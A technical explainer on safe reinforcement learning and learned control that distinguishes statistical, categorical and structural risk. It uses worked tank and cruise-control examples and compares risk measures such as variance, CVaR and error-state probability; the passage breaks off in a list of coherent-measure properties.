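# Types of risk in learning-based control: statistical, categorical and structural

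## Learned controllers and three kinds of risk

Learning-based control uses data to build or improve a controller, the part of a machine that determines from moment to moment what the machine does. Robots, drones and driver-assistance systems all have controllers, and engineers turn to learning when they don't know the machine or its surroundings well enough to write a good one by hand. The field combines ideas from control theory and reinforcement learning. In control theory, engineers derive a controller from a mathematical model of the machine, and its guarantees hold for the conditions the model covers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe reinforcement learning as more adaptable but weaker in formal guarantees,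 and see promise in combining the two approaches.

A learned controller can be risky in three ways. Its results may vary widely from run to run, it may enter states that count as unsafe, or the model and approximations behind it may be wrong. These can be called statistical, categorical and structural risk, respectively. Distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

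### The control loop

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it behind other traffic, is a familiar controller. The car measures its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, sets the throttle and brakes, moves a little, and measures again. The measured quantities make up the *state*, x. The throttle and brake command is the *action*, u. Whatever affects the car but lies outside the controller's command, such as a gust of wind or the driver ahead touching the brakes, is the *disturbance*, w. Together they determine the state one time step later, x':

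x' = f(x, u, w)

The function f is the system's *dynamics*. Brunke and colleagues write the same equation with a time index and treat w as a random draw from a distribution. Reinforcement learning papers usually give the probability of each next state instead, which is equivalent.

A *policy*, π, is the rule that chooses an action from the observed state, u = π(x); "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. A *reward*, r, scores each step, for instance with points for staying near the set speed and deductions for hard braking. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

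R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Control engineers more often minimise a cost, which amounts to a reward with the sign reversed. Because w is random, the same policy on the same road gives a different return each time. Usage wobbles on this point. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the expected sum, then go on to discuss its variance, which makes sense only for the sum over a single run. The single-run meaning is the useful one here, since an expectation has no spread.

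Nobody knows f exactly, so the designer or learner assumes a *nominal model* in its place. A cruise controller's nominal model might assume a certain weight of car, a dry road and brakes that act at once. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as the nominal model plus an unknown part that must be learned from data. Their example of the unknown part is the mass distribution of a payload that a robot carries.

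Learning can enter this loop at several points. An engineer can fit a model of f to recorded states and actions, then compute a policy from the model. A program can learn a *value function*, which estimates the expected return from each state or from each action in that state, and pick the action with the highest estimate. It can also adjust the policy directly, without a model or value function, until the estimated return stops rising. Or the engineer can keep an existing controller and use data to learn only a correction to its commands. The choice affects where errors come from. Joseph, Velez and Roy (2018), in *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a model fitted to minimize prediction error can still produce an arbitrarily bad policy if the designer chose an unsuitable family of models.

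### Three kinds of risk

*Statistical risk* is the spread of the return, or its bad tail, when the designer takes the probabilities as known. García and Fernández reproduce a small example by Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, while the second always returns 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximises the average therefore picks the first, even though it can return as little as 44 + 2γ, which is 266 less than the second. No state is off limits and the model is exactly right, so a low return comes only from chance. The equivalent in the car is a policy that saves a little fuel on most trips but wastes a lot on the few with a strong headwind.

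*Categorical risk* is the possibility of entering a state, or showing a behaviour, that someone has classed as unsafe. For the car, this might be a gap of under ten metres at motorway speed. Such a state is still unsafe even if the rest of the trip earns a good return. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter learning to hover. A learner that sometimes takes random actions may crash it repeatedly, and a crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own. Designers differ in how strictly they enforce the boundary, from a penalty to an outright ban. A policy whose returns vary little can still enter unsafe states, as Geibel and Wysotzki observed in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), which defines risk as the probability of reaching an "error state".

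*Structural risk* is the possibility of harm from an error in the model, in the approximation or in the assumption that the system doesn't change. Suppose the cruise controller learned to brake in an empty car. If the owner then hitches up a loaded trailer, the car needs more road to stop than the controller allows for. The engineers computed every probability, including that of a collision, for the car without the trailer, so those probabilities no longer apply.

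A single accident can involve more than one kind of risk. If the car with the trailer closes to eight metres, it has entered a forbidden state, and it did so because its model was wrong. Some methods also address two kinds at once. For example, the controller in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) keeps the expected state inside a safe set and reduces the variance of constraint violations.

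### Chance and lack of knowledge

Much of this literature also distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is chance in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is the modeller's lack of knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, suggest that engineers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise.

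Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, express the split through the law of total variance. Let y be the quantity to predict and θ the unknown parameters of the model. Then, given the data so far,

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the average variance that would remain if θ were known. The second, the epistemic part, is the variance of the predicted mean as θ ranges over the values that the data still allow. Suppose a car's brakes are equally likely to be good or worn. Good brakes stop it in 40 metres on average and worn ones in 50, with a standard deviation of 3 metres in both cases. The aleatoric term is then 9 square metres and the epistemic term is 25, for a total variance of 34. Inspecting the brakes would eliminate the epistemic term but leave the aleatoric term unchanged.

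Statistical risk roughly corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and structural risk to epistemic uncertainty, but the correspondence has enough exceptions to mislead anyone who relies on it.

The probabilities used to describe statistical risk are themselves estimates. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind loads on a building, where the gusts are random but the engineer's distribution of gusts comes from limited records. They work through a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If those four numbers are exact, the probability of failure is 0.0027. If they are estimates, the probability depends on how far off they are. For example, if each mean is two units closer to the other, the probability is about 0.008,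 roughly three times as high. Estimates of the tail of a controller's return can be wrong in the same way.

Variation between runs can also come from training. Training the same network twice on the same data, from different random starting points, can produce two controllers that behave differently. Haußmann and colleagues count this variation as epistemic, because better optimisation or combining several trained networks reduces it.

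Categorical risk can come from chance or from the learner's lack of knowledge. The car may get too close to another vehicle because the driver ahead braked unusually hard, or because the learner had no experience of a motorcycle cutting in. Work on safe exploration, which tries to keep a system safe while it learns, mostly concerns the second case; *SHAPO* (2026) describes it as a matter of epistemic uncertainty in regions where data are scarce. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, separately estimates the risk of a safety violation and the epistemic uncertainty about that prediction. If either exceeds a threshold, a recovery action replaces the proposed one, so an action with low predicted risk can still be rejected if the prediction is too uncertain.

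Structural risk is epistemic, but more of the same data often does not reduce it. Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty by source. Variability from training and from a small sample both shrink with effort. Misspecification remains even with infinite data, because no model in the family matches the truth and training can at best find the closest one. Domain shift, where the system in use differs from the one that supplied the data, also survives any amount of data from the old system, so a thousand more hours of driving the empty car would teach the controller nothing about the trailer.

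The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model the engineer chose. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random in a model that ignores the details of the throw but would be predictable in one that tracked them all. They make an exception for quantum events, where standard theory allows no such refinement. A National Academies panel accepted the same point about earthquake hazard. In the car, hills are random disturbances until someone installs a map with gradients. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) concludes that no exact split is possible, and reports evidence that estimators meant for aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones did. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic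 Uncertainty* (2024) adds that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and conflate several concepts under them.

The distinction is still worth keeping because it affects what to do next. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models of dynamics, notes that epistemic uncertainty is a reason to gather information or restrict operation, whereas aleatoric uncertainty may call for robust control even after more data have been collected. The word "statistical" may confuse readers from physics, where it describes uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate. Statistical risk here means almost the opposite, the part of the risk that would remain even if the probabilities were known perfectly.

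### How the literature divides the field

The three labels classify what can go wrong, but they do not appear to form an established taxonomy. Surveys have divided the field in other ways.

García and Fernández sorted methods by the part of the learning algorithm they change. One branch changes the optimisation criterion, the quantity that the learner maximises. It includes worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria, along with others borrowed largely from finance. The other branch keeps the criterion and changes exploration, using either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations and a teacher's advice, or a risk measure that guides the choice of actions. This classification does not match the three kinds of risk. The worst-case group includes methods for "inherent uncertainty", meaning chance, and methods for "parameter uncertainty", meaning an inexact model. The risk-sensitive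 group includes methods that penalise the variance of the return, which is a statistical risk, and Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which penalises the probability of an error state, a categorical risk.

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at how researchers represent risk in the problems they set. They observe that each approach to safe reinforcement learning relies on a specific representation of risk, made for a particular problem or domain. Researchers have to account for those differences when they compare approaches or apply a technique from one domain in another. The 2015 survey includes, for example, a program learning to fly a helicopter, where the risk is a crash (categorical), and a program managing an investment portfolio, where the risk is the variance of the return (statistical). A method that works for one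 of these problems may be of little use for the other.

Both works are now dated. Brunke and colleagues reported in 2021 that the number of publications on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens to over a thousand within a few years, and the mapping is from 2023.

Other papers divide the subject differently. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sorts methods by whether they replace a dangerous action, project it onto a safe one, or mask it from the learner's options. *RE-SAC* (2026), on the control of bus fleets, refers to aleatoric and epistemic risks. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that risk assessments typically rely on an expectation, a variance or a probability alone. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists at least five definitions of "safe", one of which requires that the learner can always return to any state it has visited.

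*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) comes closest to combining all three kinds of risk in one definition. It defines safety as reducing both risk, meaning the expected cost of harm under a known distribution, and epistemic uncertainty, where the distribution is partly or wholly unknown. An outcome counts as harm only if its cost exceeds a threshold, which makes the definition partly categorical.

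Varshney also discusses *structural risk minimisation*, a term from statistical learning theory that is easily confused with reducing structural risk. It means limiting the complexity of a model class. "Risk" here is the expected prediction error, and the "structure" is a nested series of function classes, each containing the one before. Because a large class can fit chance patterns in a small data set, the method chooses the class with the lowest sum of the error on the data and a penalty for complexity. Joseph and colleagues apply the idea to control by choosing how rich a class of policies the available data can support. This guards against overfitting but not against the trailer, because, as Varshney points out, the principle assumes that the training samples come from the true distribution. When the learner is fitting a model of the dynamics, the method can even increase structural risk,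 since a smaller class is more likely to exclude the true dynamics.

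## Working out which kinds of risk a controller has

An engineer can usually find out which kinds of risk a controller has by asking three questions about it:

- If the model were exact, would the spread of results still matter?
- Is there an event that no reward can offset?
- Which assumption, if false, would void the design?

Many controllers have all three kinds of risk. The question about spread identifies statistical risk, the one about an event categorical risk, and the one about assumptions structural risk.

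### What the questions mean

If the model is exact, runs differ only by chance. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. An operator who runs the machine thousands of times and keeps the total should take the gamble, because it averages 5.5 and the spread hardly matters over that many runs. An operator who runs it once and needs at least 4 to cover costs should refuse. The policies are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell whether the spread matters by studying the controller alone. The answer depends on who bears the results and how many runs they can average over.

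Geibel and Wysotzki describe an event that no reward can offset in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their example is a chemical plant where the return is the yield, and too high a temperature or pressure may cause an explosion. They think it inappropriate to count the explosion as a deduction from the yield, for instance when lives are at stake. One way to test a candidate event is to imagine a larger and larger reward for the rest of the run. If some reward would justify the event, it can be deducted from the return; otherwise, its probability needs a separate limit. The limit need not be zero, since some chance of an explosion may be unavoidable, but a higher yield shouldn't raise it. Researchers model this kind of risk more often than they model spread. In their mapping of the literature, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues counted 36 uses of hazard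 states and 32 of "death states", where the learner fails at its task, against 10 of variance in the reward.

Every controller design relies on assumptions. It helps to list them all and work out what would happen to the design if each one were false, before estimating how likely that is. Some false assumptions only make the controller perform worse, while others leave the engineer with a controller that doesn't work at all.

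### A worked example: holding the level of a tank

Suppose a controller has to hold the liquid in a tank at a target level. Let x be the deviation from the target in metres. In each time step, random variation in the inflow changes the level by w, which is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The controller adjusts the outflow so as to lower the level by u. The nominal model is

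x' = x − u + w

and the policy is u = kx, where k, the *gain*, sets how much of the deviation the controller tries to remove in one step. The tank overflows or runs too low if the level strays more than 0.4 m from the target in either direction. The engineer has to choose between k = 1, which tries to remove the whole deviation at once, and k = 0.5, which removes half.

Substituting the policy into the model gives x' = (1 − k)x + w. Once the tank has been running for a while, the variance v of the level is the same from one step to the next, so v = (1 − k)²v + 0.01 and therefore

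v = 0.01 / (1 − (1 − k)²)

With k = 1, the standard deviation of the level is 0.100 m. The limits are four standard deviations away, and the probability that the level is outside them at any given step is about 0.000063. With k = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.115 m and the probability is about 0.00053, more than eight times as high. If a step lasts one minute, the level is outside the limits for about one minute in every eleven days with k = 1, and about one minute in every 31 hours with k = 0.5.

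So far k = 1 is better, because its results vary less and it violates the limits less often. An engineer who stopped here would choose it, and a learner trained for long enough in a simulator built from the same equation would also arrive at it.

Now consider the assumptions. One is that the noise has a standard deviation of exactly 0.1 m. If it is really 0.11 m, the violation probability for k = 1 rises to about 0.00028. That is more than four times the calculated figure, but the controller still works. Another assumption is that the valve responds at once. Suppose it actually takes one step to respond, so that the controller is always correcting the previous deviation:

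x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1) + w(t)

The variance becomes

v = 0.01 × (1 + k) / (k(1 − k)(2 + k))

For k = 0.5 this gives a standard deviation of 0.155 m and a violation probability of about 1%. This is much worse than the model predicted, but the level still returns to the target after a disturbance. For k = 1 the formula divides by zero. A single upward disturbance of 0.1 m, with no further noise, makes the deviation cycle indefinitely through 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0, because each correction arrives a step late and pushes the level past the target. Real noise adds a new oscillation at every step. Starting from the target, the standard deviation reaches 0.4 m after 24 steps and 0.63 m after 60.

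| Gain | Delay in the valve | Standard deviation of the level | Probability of being outside the limits at a given step |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | none | 0.100 m | 0.000063 |
| k = 0.5 | none | 0.115 m | 0.00053 |
| k = 0.5 | one step | 0.155 m | about 0.01 |
| k = 1 | one step | grows without limit | 0.32 after 24 steps, 0.53 after 60 |

The gain with the lower statistical and categorical risk therefore has the higher structural risk. No calculation with the nominal model would have revealed this, because the model doesn't include the delay. k = 1 even looks cautious in that model, since it lies in the middle of the range of stable gains, which runs from 0 to 2.

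### Good performance and fragile control

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same as in the toy tank example in a problem that control engineers have known since the 1970s. The system is unstable, and the controller receives only a noisy measurement of part of its state. The textbook optimal controller is notoriously fragile and fails if the actuator is 0.07% stronger than modeled or about 2% weaker. Their learned controller reached a cost about 8% above the optimum and failed if the actuator was 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker. The reward gave the learner no reason to avoid this fragility, and too little data can't explain it, because Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected return exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

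They chose this system because it is a known bad case. Their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft, is more ordinary. They trained 25 controllers for it, all with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. The change in actuator strength that each controller was guaranteed to withstand ranged from 1.3% to 31%. Controllers with nearly the same cost can thus differ greatly in structural risk, and an engineer who looks only at the cost can't see the difference.

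In the unstable system, training with stronger random disturbances made the controller less tolerant of changes in the actuator. Venkataraman and Seiler explain that noise enters the loop from outside, whereas a model error is inside it and acts on the controller's own commands. Multiplying those commands by a random factor during training improved the tolerance but somewhat reduced performance.

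An engineer can also measure directly how much of a particular error a controller tolerates. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to do this for delay without a model. The experimenter starts the system near its target, feeds the controller observations that are d steps old, and checks whether the system settles. Repeating this for different values of d gives the *delay margin*, the longest delay the loop can withstand. In the tank, k = 0.5 remains stable with a delay of two steps and fails at three, while k = 1 fails at one. When an error's form is unknown but its size is bounded, the small-gain test gives a sufficient condition for stability. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) applies this test to learned controllers.

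### Why variance cannot stand in for safety

Statistical and categorical risk can't be merged in general, because a controller with steady results isn't necessarily safe. For example, a controller that always crashes has the same result every time, so the variance of its results is zero. Merging them does work for the tank, where the level is normally distributed around the target and the limits are on the level itself, so a smaller variance always means fewer violations.

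Suppose a crash reduces the return by L, nothing else affects the return, and the controller crashes with probability p. The variance of the return is then p(1 − p)L². This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls symmetrically on either side, so a controller that crashes in 90% of runs has the same variance as one that crashes in 10%.

Most methods that penalise variance also take the average into account, for example by maximising the expected return minus a constant c times the variance. They can still favour a controller that crashes more often. With L = 10 and c = 0.5, a controller that crashes in 80% of runs has an average return of −8 and a variance of 16, so it scores −16. A controller that always crashes has an average return of −10 and no variance, so it scores −10 and the learner would prefer it. A controller that crashes in 20% of runs also scores −10, the same as one that always crashes.

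Variance can also mislead in subtler ways. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) constructs a system that switches at random between several states and offers two actions. One policy exposes the learner to a reward component that can fall arbitrarily low with positive probability, and another avoids it. If that component is small enough, ranking the policies by the variance of their total reward can make the exposed policy appear less risky.

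### Risk as the probability of an error

Geibel and Wysotzki avoid these problems because their definition of risk, the probability of reaching an error state, doesn't refer to the return. A run ends as soon as it enters such a state. If Φ is the set of error states, the risk of a policy π from a starting state x is

ρ(x) = P(some later state is in Φ | start at x, follow π)

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses the definition for learners that must avoid damage while they explore, and also counts injury to people or objects outside the system as an error.

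Geibel and Wysotzki prove that this kind of risk, the probability that a run ends in an error state, is an expected sum of costs with no discounting. A learner can therefore estimate it from experience in the same way that it estimates the expected return. The proof adds an artificial state, to which the system moves after a run has ended. It also adds a second signal, a cost, that equals 1 on the move from an error state to the artificial state and 0 on every other move. The total cost is 1 for a run that ends in an error and 0 for any other run, so if a run ends in an error with probability ρ, the expected total cost is also ρ.

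The goal is then to maximise the expected return V while keeping the risk below a threshold ω that the user sets. The algorithm does this indirectly, by maximising a weighted combination

ξV − ρ

where ξ is a weight of zero or more. It begins with ξ = 0, so that only the risk counts, and learns the policy with approximately the lowest risk. This already tells the user whether the threshold is achievable. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, which gives the return more influence, and relearns the policy each time, starting from the estimates it already has. It stops when the risk from some starting state rises above ω.

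Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a grid of 6 × 6 squares. The eleven squares along two edges are error states. One goal is next to these edges and the other is in the far corner. The learner moves one square at a time, but with probability 0.21 it slips in one of the three directions it didn't choose. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes reaching a goal sooner worth more. The risk threshold is 0.13.

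The policy with the lowest risk has a mean value of 0.442 over the starting squares. Under it, the only squares with a risk above the threshold are the eleven error states. The policy with the highest value reaches 0.46, but the number of unsafe squares rises to 13 because its actions in two squares next to the edges are riskier. The two policies also head for different goals from some squares. From three squares in from both edges, for example, the low-risk policy heads for the distant corner instead of the nearby goal. The algorithm stops at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two, which takes some of the shorter routes and still has only eleven unsafe squares. The highest-value policy gains only about 4% in value over the lowest-risk one, so the grid mainly shows that the method works as intended.

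#### Why not use a large penalty?

An alternative is to subtract a large number from the return whenever the system enters an error state. If the return and the risk use the same discount factor, subtracting 1/ξ for an error leads to the same policies as maximising ξV − ρ. A weight ξ of 0.64, for example, corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56. But a user who picks the penalty doesn't know what probability of error will result, whereas the algorithm lets the user pick that probability and then searches for the corresponding weight.

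A penalty may also fail to capture what the user wants for theoretical reasons. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward function can rank every possible policy in the same order as an objective combining several rewards only when that ranking follows a weighted sum of their expected totals. "Maximise production as long as safety reaches a certain level" isn't a weighted sum, so no single reward reproduces it, except in special cases such as when every policy meets the safety level anyway. The same is true of strict priorities, where production only breaks ties between equally safe policies. They prove a similar result for aversion to spread, which economists represent by applying a curve to the outcome so that each further gain counts for less. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward function can produce such a curve in the return over all possible runs. Intuitively, whether a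 gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the learner has already collected, but an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action.

This is a demanding standard. If a reward only has to rank the best policy first, a suitable one exists for any fixed rule that maps states to actions. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter version because learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. An engineer who answers yes to either the question about spread or the one about an event will probably need a method designed for that purpose, and more careful tuning of the reward may not be enough.

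Geibel and Wysotzki call the weighting algorithm a heuristic. At each value of ξ, it solves a problem that a single reward could express, so it can miss better policies that satisfy the threshold. It may also oscillate instead of converging if return and risk have different discount factors. Using a discounted risk guarantees convergence if the number of states is finite, but underestimates the probability of an error.

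#### The feed tank

The most useful experiment in the paper uses another tank, which supplies a distillation column. The column works best when the tank's outflow is steady at 0.8, so the reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps, while the inflow varies both predictably and at random.

This task separates statistical from categorical risk completely. A policy that always sets the outflow to 0.8 earns the best possible return, zero, in every run, so the variance of its return is zero and its worst case is optimal. But the inflow is high at the beginning. The paper's inflow figures imply that after four steps the level averages 0.74 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the probability that it is already over the limit is about 30%.

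For comparison, Geibel and Wysotzki ran an earlier risk-sensitive algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch on the task. Its risk setting ranges from risk-seeking through neutral to strongly risk-averse, but changing it made no real difference, and the algorithm learned to hold the outflow at 0.8. The algorithm did what it was designed to do, which was to avoid bad returns, since holding the outflow at 0.8 never produces them.

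The weighting algorithm does respond to the limits on the level. With a permitted violation probability of 10%, its policies had an average squared deviation from the ideal outflow of 0.02, against 0.0484 for an earlier solution by mathematical programming. With 20% permitted, the deviations were 0.00758 and 0.0123. The comparison favors the learned controller, which could observe the level and react to it, whereas the earlier solution fixed the whole schedule of outflows in advance. When the learner also had to fix its schedule in advance, it did better than the earlier solution at 20% (0.0104) but worse at 10% (0.0622). In a harder version, which also limited the chemical concentrations, the lowest risk the learner could achieve was 6.2%, so a user who wanted 5% would have found out at the start, when ξ was still zero, that this learner couldn't provide it.

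### Hazards that appear after training

The feed tank's limits were fixed before learning began. *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024, since revised) considers robots whose hazards become known only after training, such as a new no-go area on a factory floor. It makes three arguments against variance in this setting.

One argument is that a learner trained to avoid variance may become cautious in the same way everywhere, and so lose behaviours that would help against a different hazard. Another is that when both the system and the policy are deterministic, the return can have zero variance, however dangerous the route. The feed tank is a similar case, since its return doesn't vary even though its level does. The last argument is that variance measures uncertainty in the total reward, which may be unrelated to location. A route with steady reward can cross a dangerous area, while the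 reward on a safer route fluctuates harmlessly.

Their alternative starts with a library of policies that engineers have trained for various goals without regard to risk. When a hazard becomes known, the system estimates how risky each policy is with respect to it, for example from how often the policy enters the area. At each step, it scores every policy in the library by

expected return for the new task − c × risk

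and takes the best action of the policy with the highest score. It can therefore switch policies several times in one run, and no retraining takes place.

In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, a new barrier appeared after training. Reusing the library without considering risk failed in 85% of trials. TRAM failed in 26%, though the arm ended slightly further from its goal. In a simulated navigation task with a circular hazard, TRAM reduced the probability of entering the circle from 0.502 to 0.209. A method that penalised variance, using the same library, improved only modestly on the policies that ignored risk. In small grid worlds, the variance method took a cautious route even when there was no hazard, while TRAM took the more rewarding one. Chehade and colleagues also applied the scoring idea to text generation, where they combined two language models and penalised departures from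 a reference model, but their guarantees don't cover that case.

These results support the argument about location fairly well. A method unsurprisingly does better when someone specifies where the hazard is, but this still supports the argument because variance offers no way to specify it. The argument about lost behaviours is weaker. Chehade and colleagues prove that a library trained without regard to risk is at least as good in the worst case if its range of behaviour includes that of the cautious libraries, but they acknowledge that such training doesn't ensure that it will.

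TRAM also does not make the robot completely safe. It estimates risk for whole policies, and a path that combines parts of several policies can be riskier than those estimates suggest. A separate navigation experiment compared TRAM with a policy trained for about 40 minutes on the new task, with a target of at most 10% for the probability of entering the hazard. The trained policy reached the goal in 99.7% of runs but entered the hazard in 24%. With a very high c, TRAM entered the hazard in 8.6% of runs but reached the goal in only 10%. With a lower c, it reached the goal in 63% and entered the hazard in 36%.

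### Where variance is the right measure

Variance is still a useful measure of statistical risk, and in some problems only the results matter. An investor who loses money hasn't entered a forbidden state, and two portfolios with the same returns are equally good however those returns arose. The same is true of the fuel consumption of a fleet or the output of a wind farm. Chehade and colleagues themselves say that methods based on variance are valuable when the form of the risk is known in advance.

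Variance is especially suitable when returns are roughly normal, because the mean and variance then determine the whole distribution, including the probability of any bad result. If returns are lopsided, with many small gains and a few huge losses, a measure of the bad tail will usually be more informative. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Both variance and CVaR measure only statistical risk. No function of the return could have revealed the danger in the feed tank, because the return was the same whether or not the tank overflowed.

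If an overflow only means mopping the floor, the designer should include its cost in the return, where variance will reflect it. The objection to variance applies when nobody is willing to put a price on an overflow, or when the people responsible want to know its probability.

### Signs that a risk is in the wrong category

Engineers won't always answer the three questions correctly, but some mistakes leave traces.

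If changing the risk-aversion setting has no effect on the learned policy, as happened with the feed tank, the return may not reflect the danger. If so, the danger is probably a categorical risk that someone has treated as statistical. Another sign of this mistake is a penalty that needs retuning every time the reward changes. Engineers who keep retuning it are probably aiming for a fixed probability, and would do better to state that probability directly.

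The opposite mistake is to forbid an event that enough reward could offset. If operators keep granting exceptions to a limit when production is behind schedule, their behaviour suggests that some reward does offset the event, in which case it should be penalised rather than forbidden. A controller that hardly does its job is a more ambiguous sign of this mistake. The limit may be stricter than necessary, but the learner may also have had too few good behaviours to choose from, as could be the case for TRAM at its safest setting.

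Structural risk that engineers mistake for bad luck is perhaps the most dangerous case, because the natural response is to collect more data or wait for the average to improve. For the tank with the slow valve, with k = 0.5 and one-minute steps, the model predicts less than one minute a day outside the limits, but the actual time is about 14 minutes. A few days of logs would make chance an unlikely explanation. The errors would also show a pattern, whereas if the model were right, the difference between the predicted and actual levels would be pure noise. With the delay, the level tends to be higher than predicted after it has just risen and lower after it has just fallen, because the valve hasn't yet responded to the latest change.

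Simulation won't reveal the problem if the simulator contains the same false assumption. For controllers trained in simulation and then used in the real world, Skalse and Abate suggest forbidding states from which the system could quickly become unsafe, as well as the unsafe states themselves. This allows for some error in the simulator. In the tank, it would mean a tighter limit than 0.4 m, which would help somewhat with k = 0.5 but not with k = 1, where the oscillation eventually exceeds any limit.

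## Limiting the spread of outcomes

An engineer who wants to limit the spread of outcomes has to choose how to measure it, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose one controller returns 10 in every run, while another returns 12 in 95% of runs and −20 in the remaining 5%. The second controller has the higher average, 10.4, but it ranks lower under most of the measures below.

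### Scoring one gamble five ways

A *risk measure* reduces a distribution of returns to a single number. Each measure below gives the certain controller a score of 10, and higher scores are better. Robotics papers often apply the same measures to costs, which reverses the signs.

The oldest of them is the *variance-penalised return* from the previous section, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in 1952:

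E[R] − c·Var(R)

The gamble's variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 32² = 48.64, so with c = 0.1 it scores 5.5. It scores higher than the certain 10 only if c is below about 0.008.

The *entropic* or exponential measure gives bad returns exponentially more weight:

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βR)]

With β = 0.1, the average inside the logarithm is 0.95 × 0.301 + 0.05 × 7.389 = 0.656, and the score is about 4.2. *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (Ma and Yu, 2019) gives an expansion in which, for small β, this measure is roughly E[R] − (β/2)·Var(R). At β = 0.01 the approximation gives 10.16, close to the exact 10.13, but at β = 0.1 it gives 8.0 instead of 4.2, because the variance doesn't reflect how lopsided the gamble is.

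*Value at risk* (VaR) is the return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest. When α is 10%, VaR is 12, since the bad runs make up only 5%. CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction, is −4, because half of those runs return −20 and half return 12. For any α of at least 5%, this gamble's CVaR is 12 − 1.6/α, so it reaches 10 only when α is 80%.

*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) combines the two ideas. For a given α, it is the highest value of −(1/β) ln(E[e^(−βR)]/α) over all positive β. It is never higher than CVaR, and here it is about −16.3.

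The last column of the table shows what happens if the bad outcome is −200 instead of −20.

| Measure | Certain 10 | 12 or −20 | 12 or −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Variance-penalised, c = 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | −212 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 10 | 4.2 | −170 |
| VaR, worst 10% | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | −4 | −94 |
| EVaR, worst 10% | 10 | −16.3 | −176 |

VaR doesn't change. It suits an operator who only cares how often the return falls below a threshold, but it is a poor choice if the size of the loss matters. The variance-penalised score of −212 is lower than the worst return the controller can produce, which suggests the measure is flawed.

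Penalising variance can make a learner reject a controller that never does worse than the alternative. Suppose one controller returns 100 in 1% of runs and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 0. The first has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so subtracting c times the variance, with c = 0.1, gives it a score of −8.9. The second scores 0, so the learner would choose it. One remedy is to penalise only outcomes worse than the mean. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* mentions *semideviation* as an alternative, which is the average shortfall below the mean, counting better outcomes as zero. The first controller's semideviation is 0.99, and subtracting this from its mean gives 0.01, so the learner would now prefer it.

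Penalising unexpectedly good outcomes makes sense in some cases. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives the example of a process that deposits material on manufactured parts. The manufacturer wants to deposit as much material as possible but also wants the parts to be alike, so an unusually thick coating is also a fault.

Anyone comparing published results should check the conventions. Some papers write the worst 10% as a level of 0.1 and others as 0.9.

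### Coherent measures

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, list four properties that define a *coherent* risk measure. Restated for returns, they are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one controller returns at least as much as another in every case, its score is at least as high.
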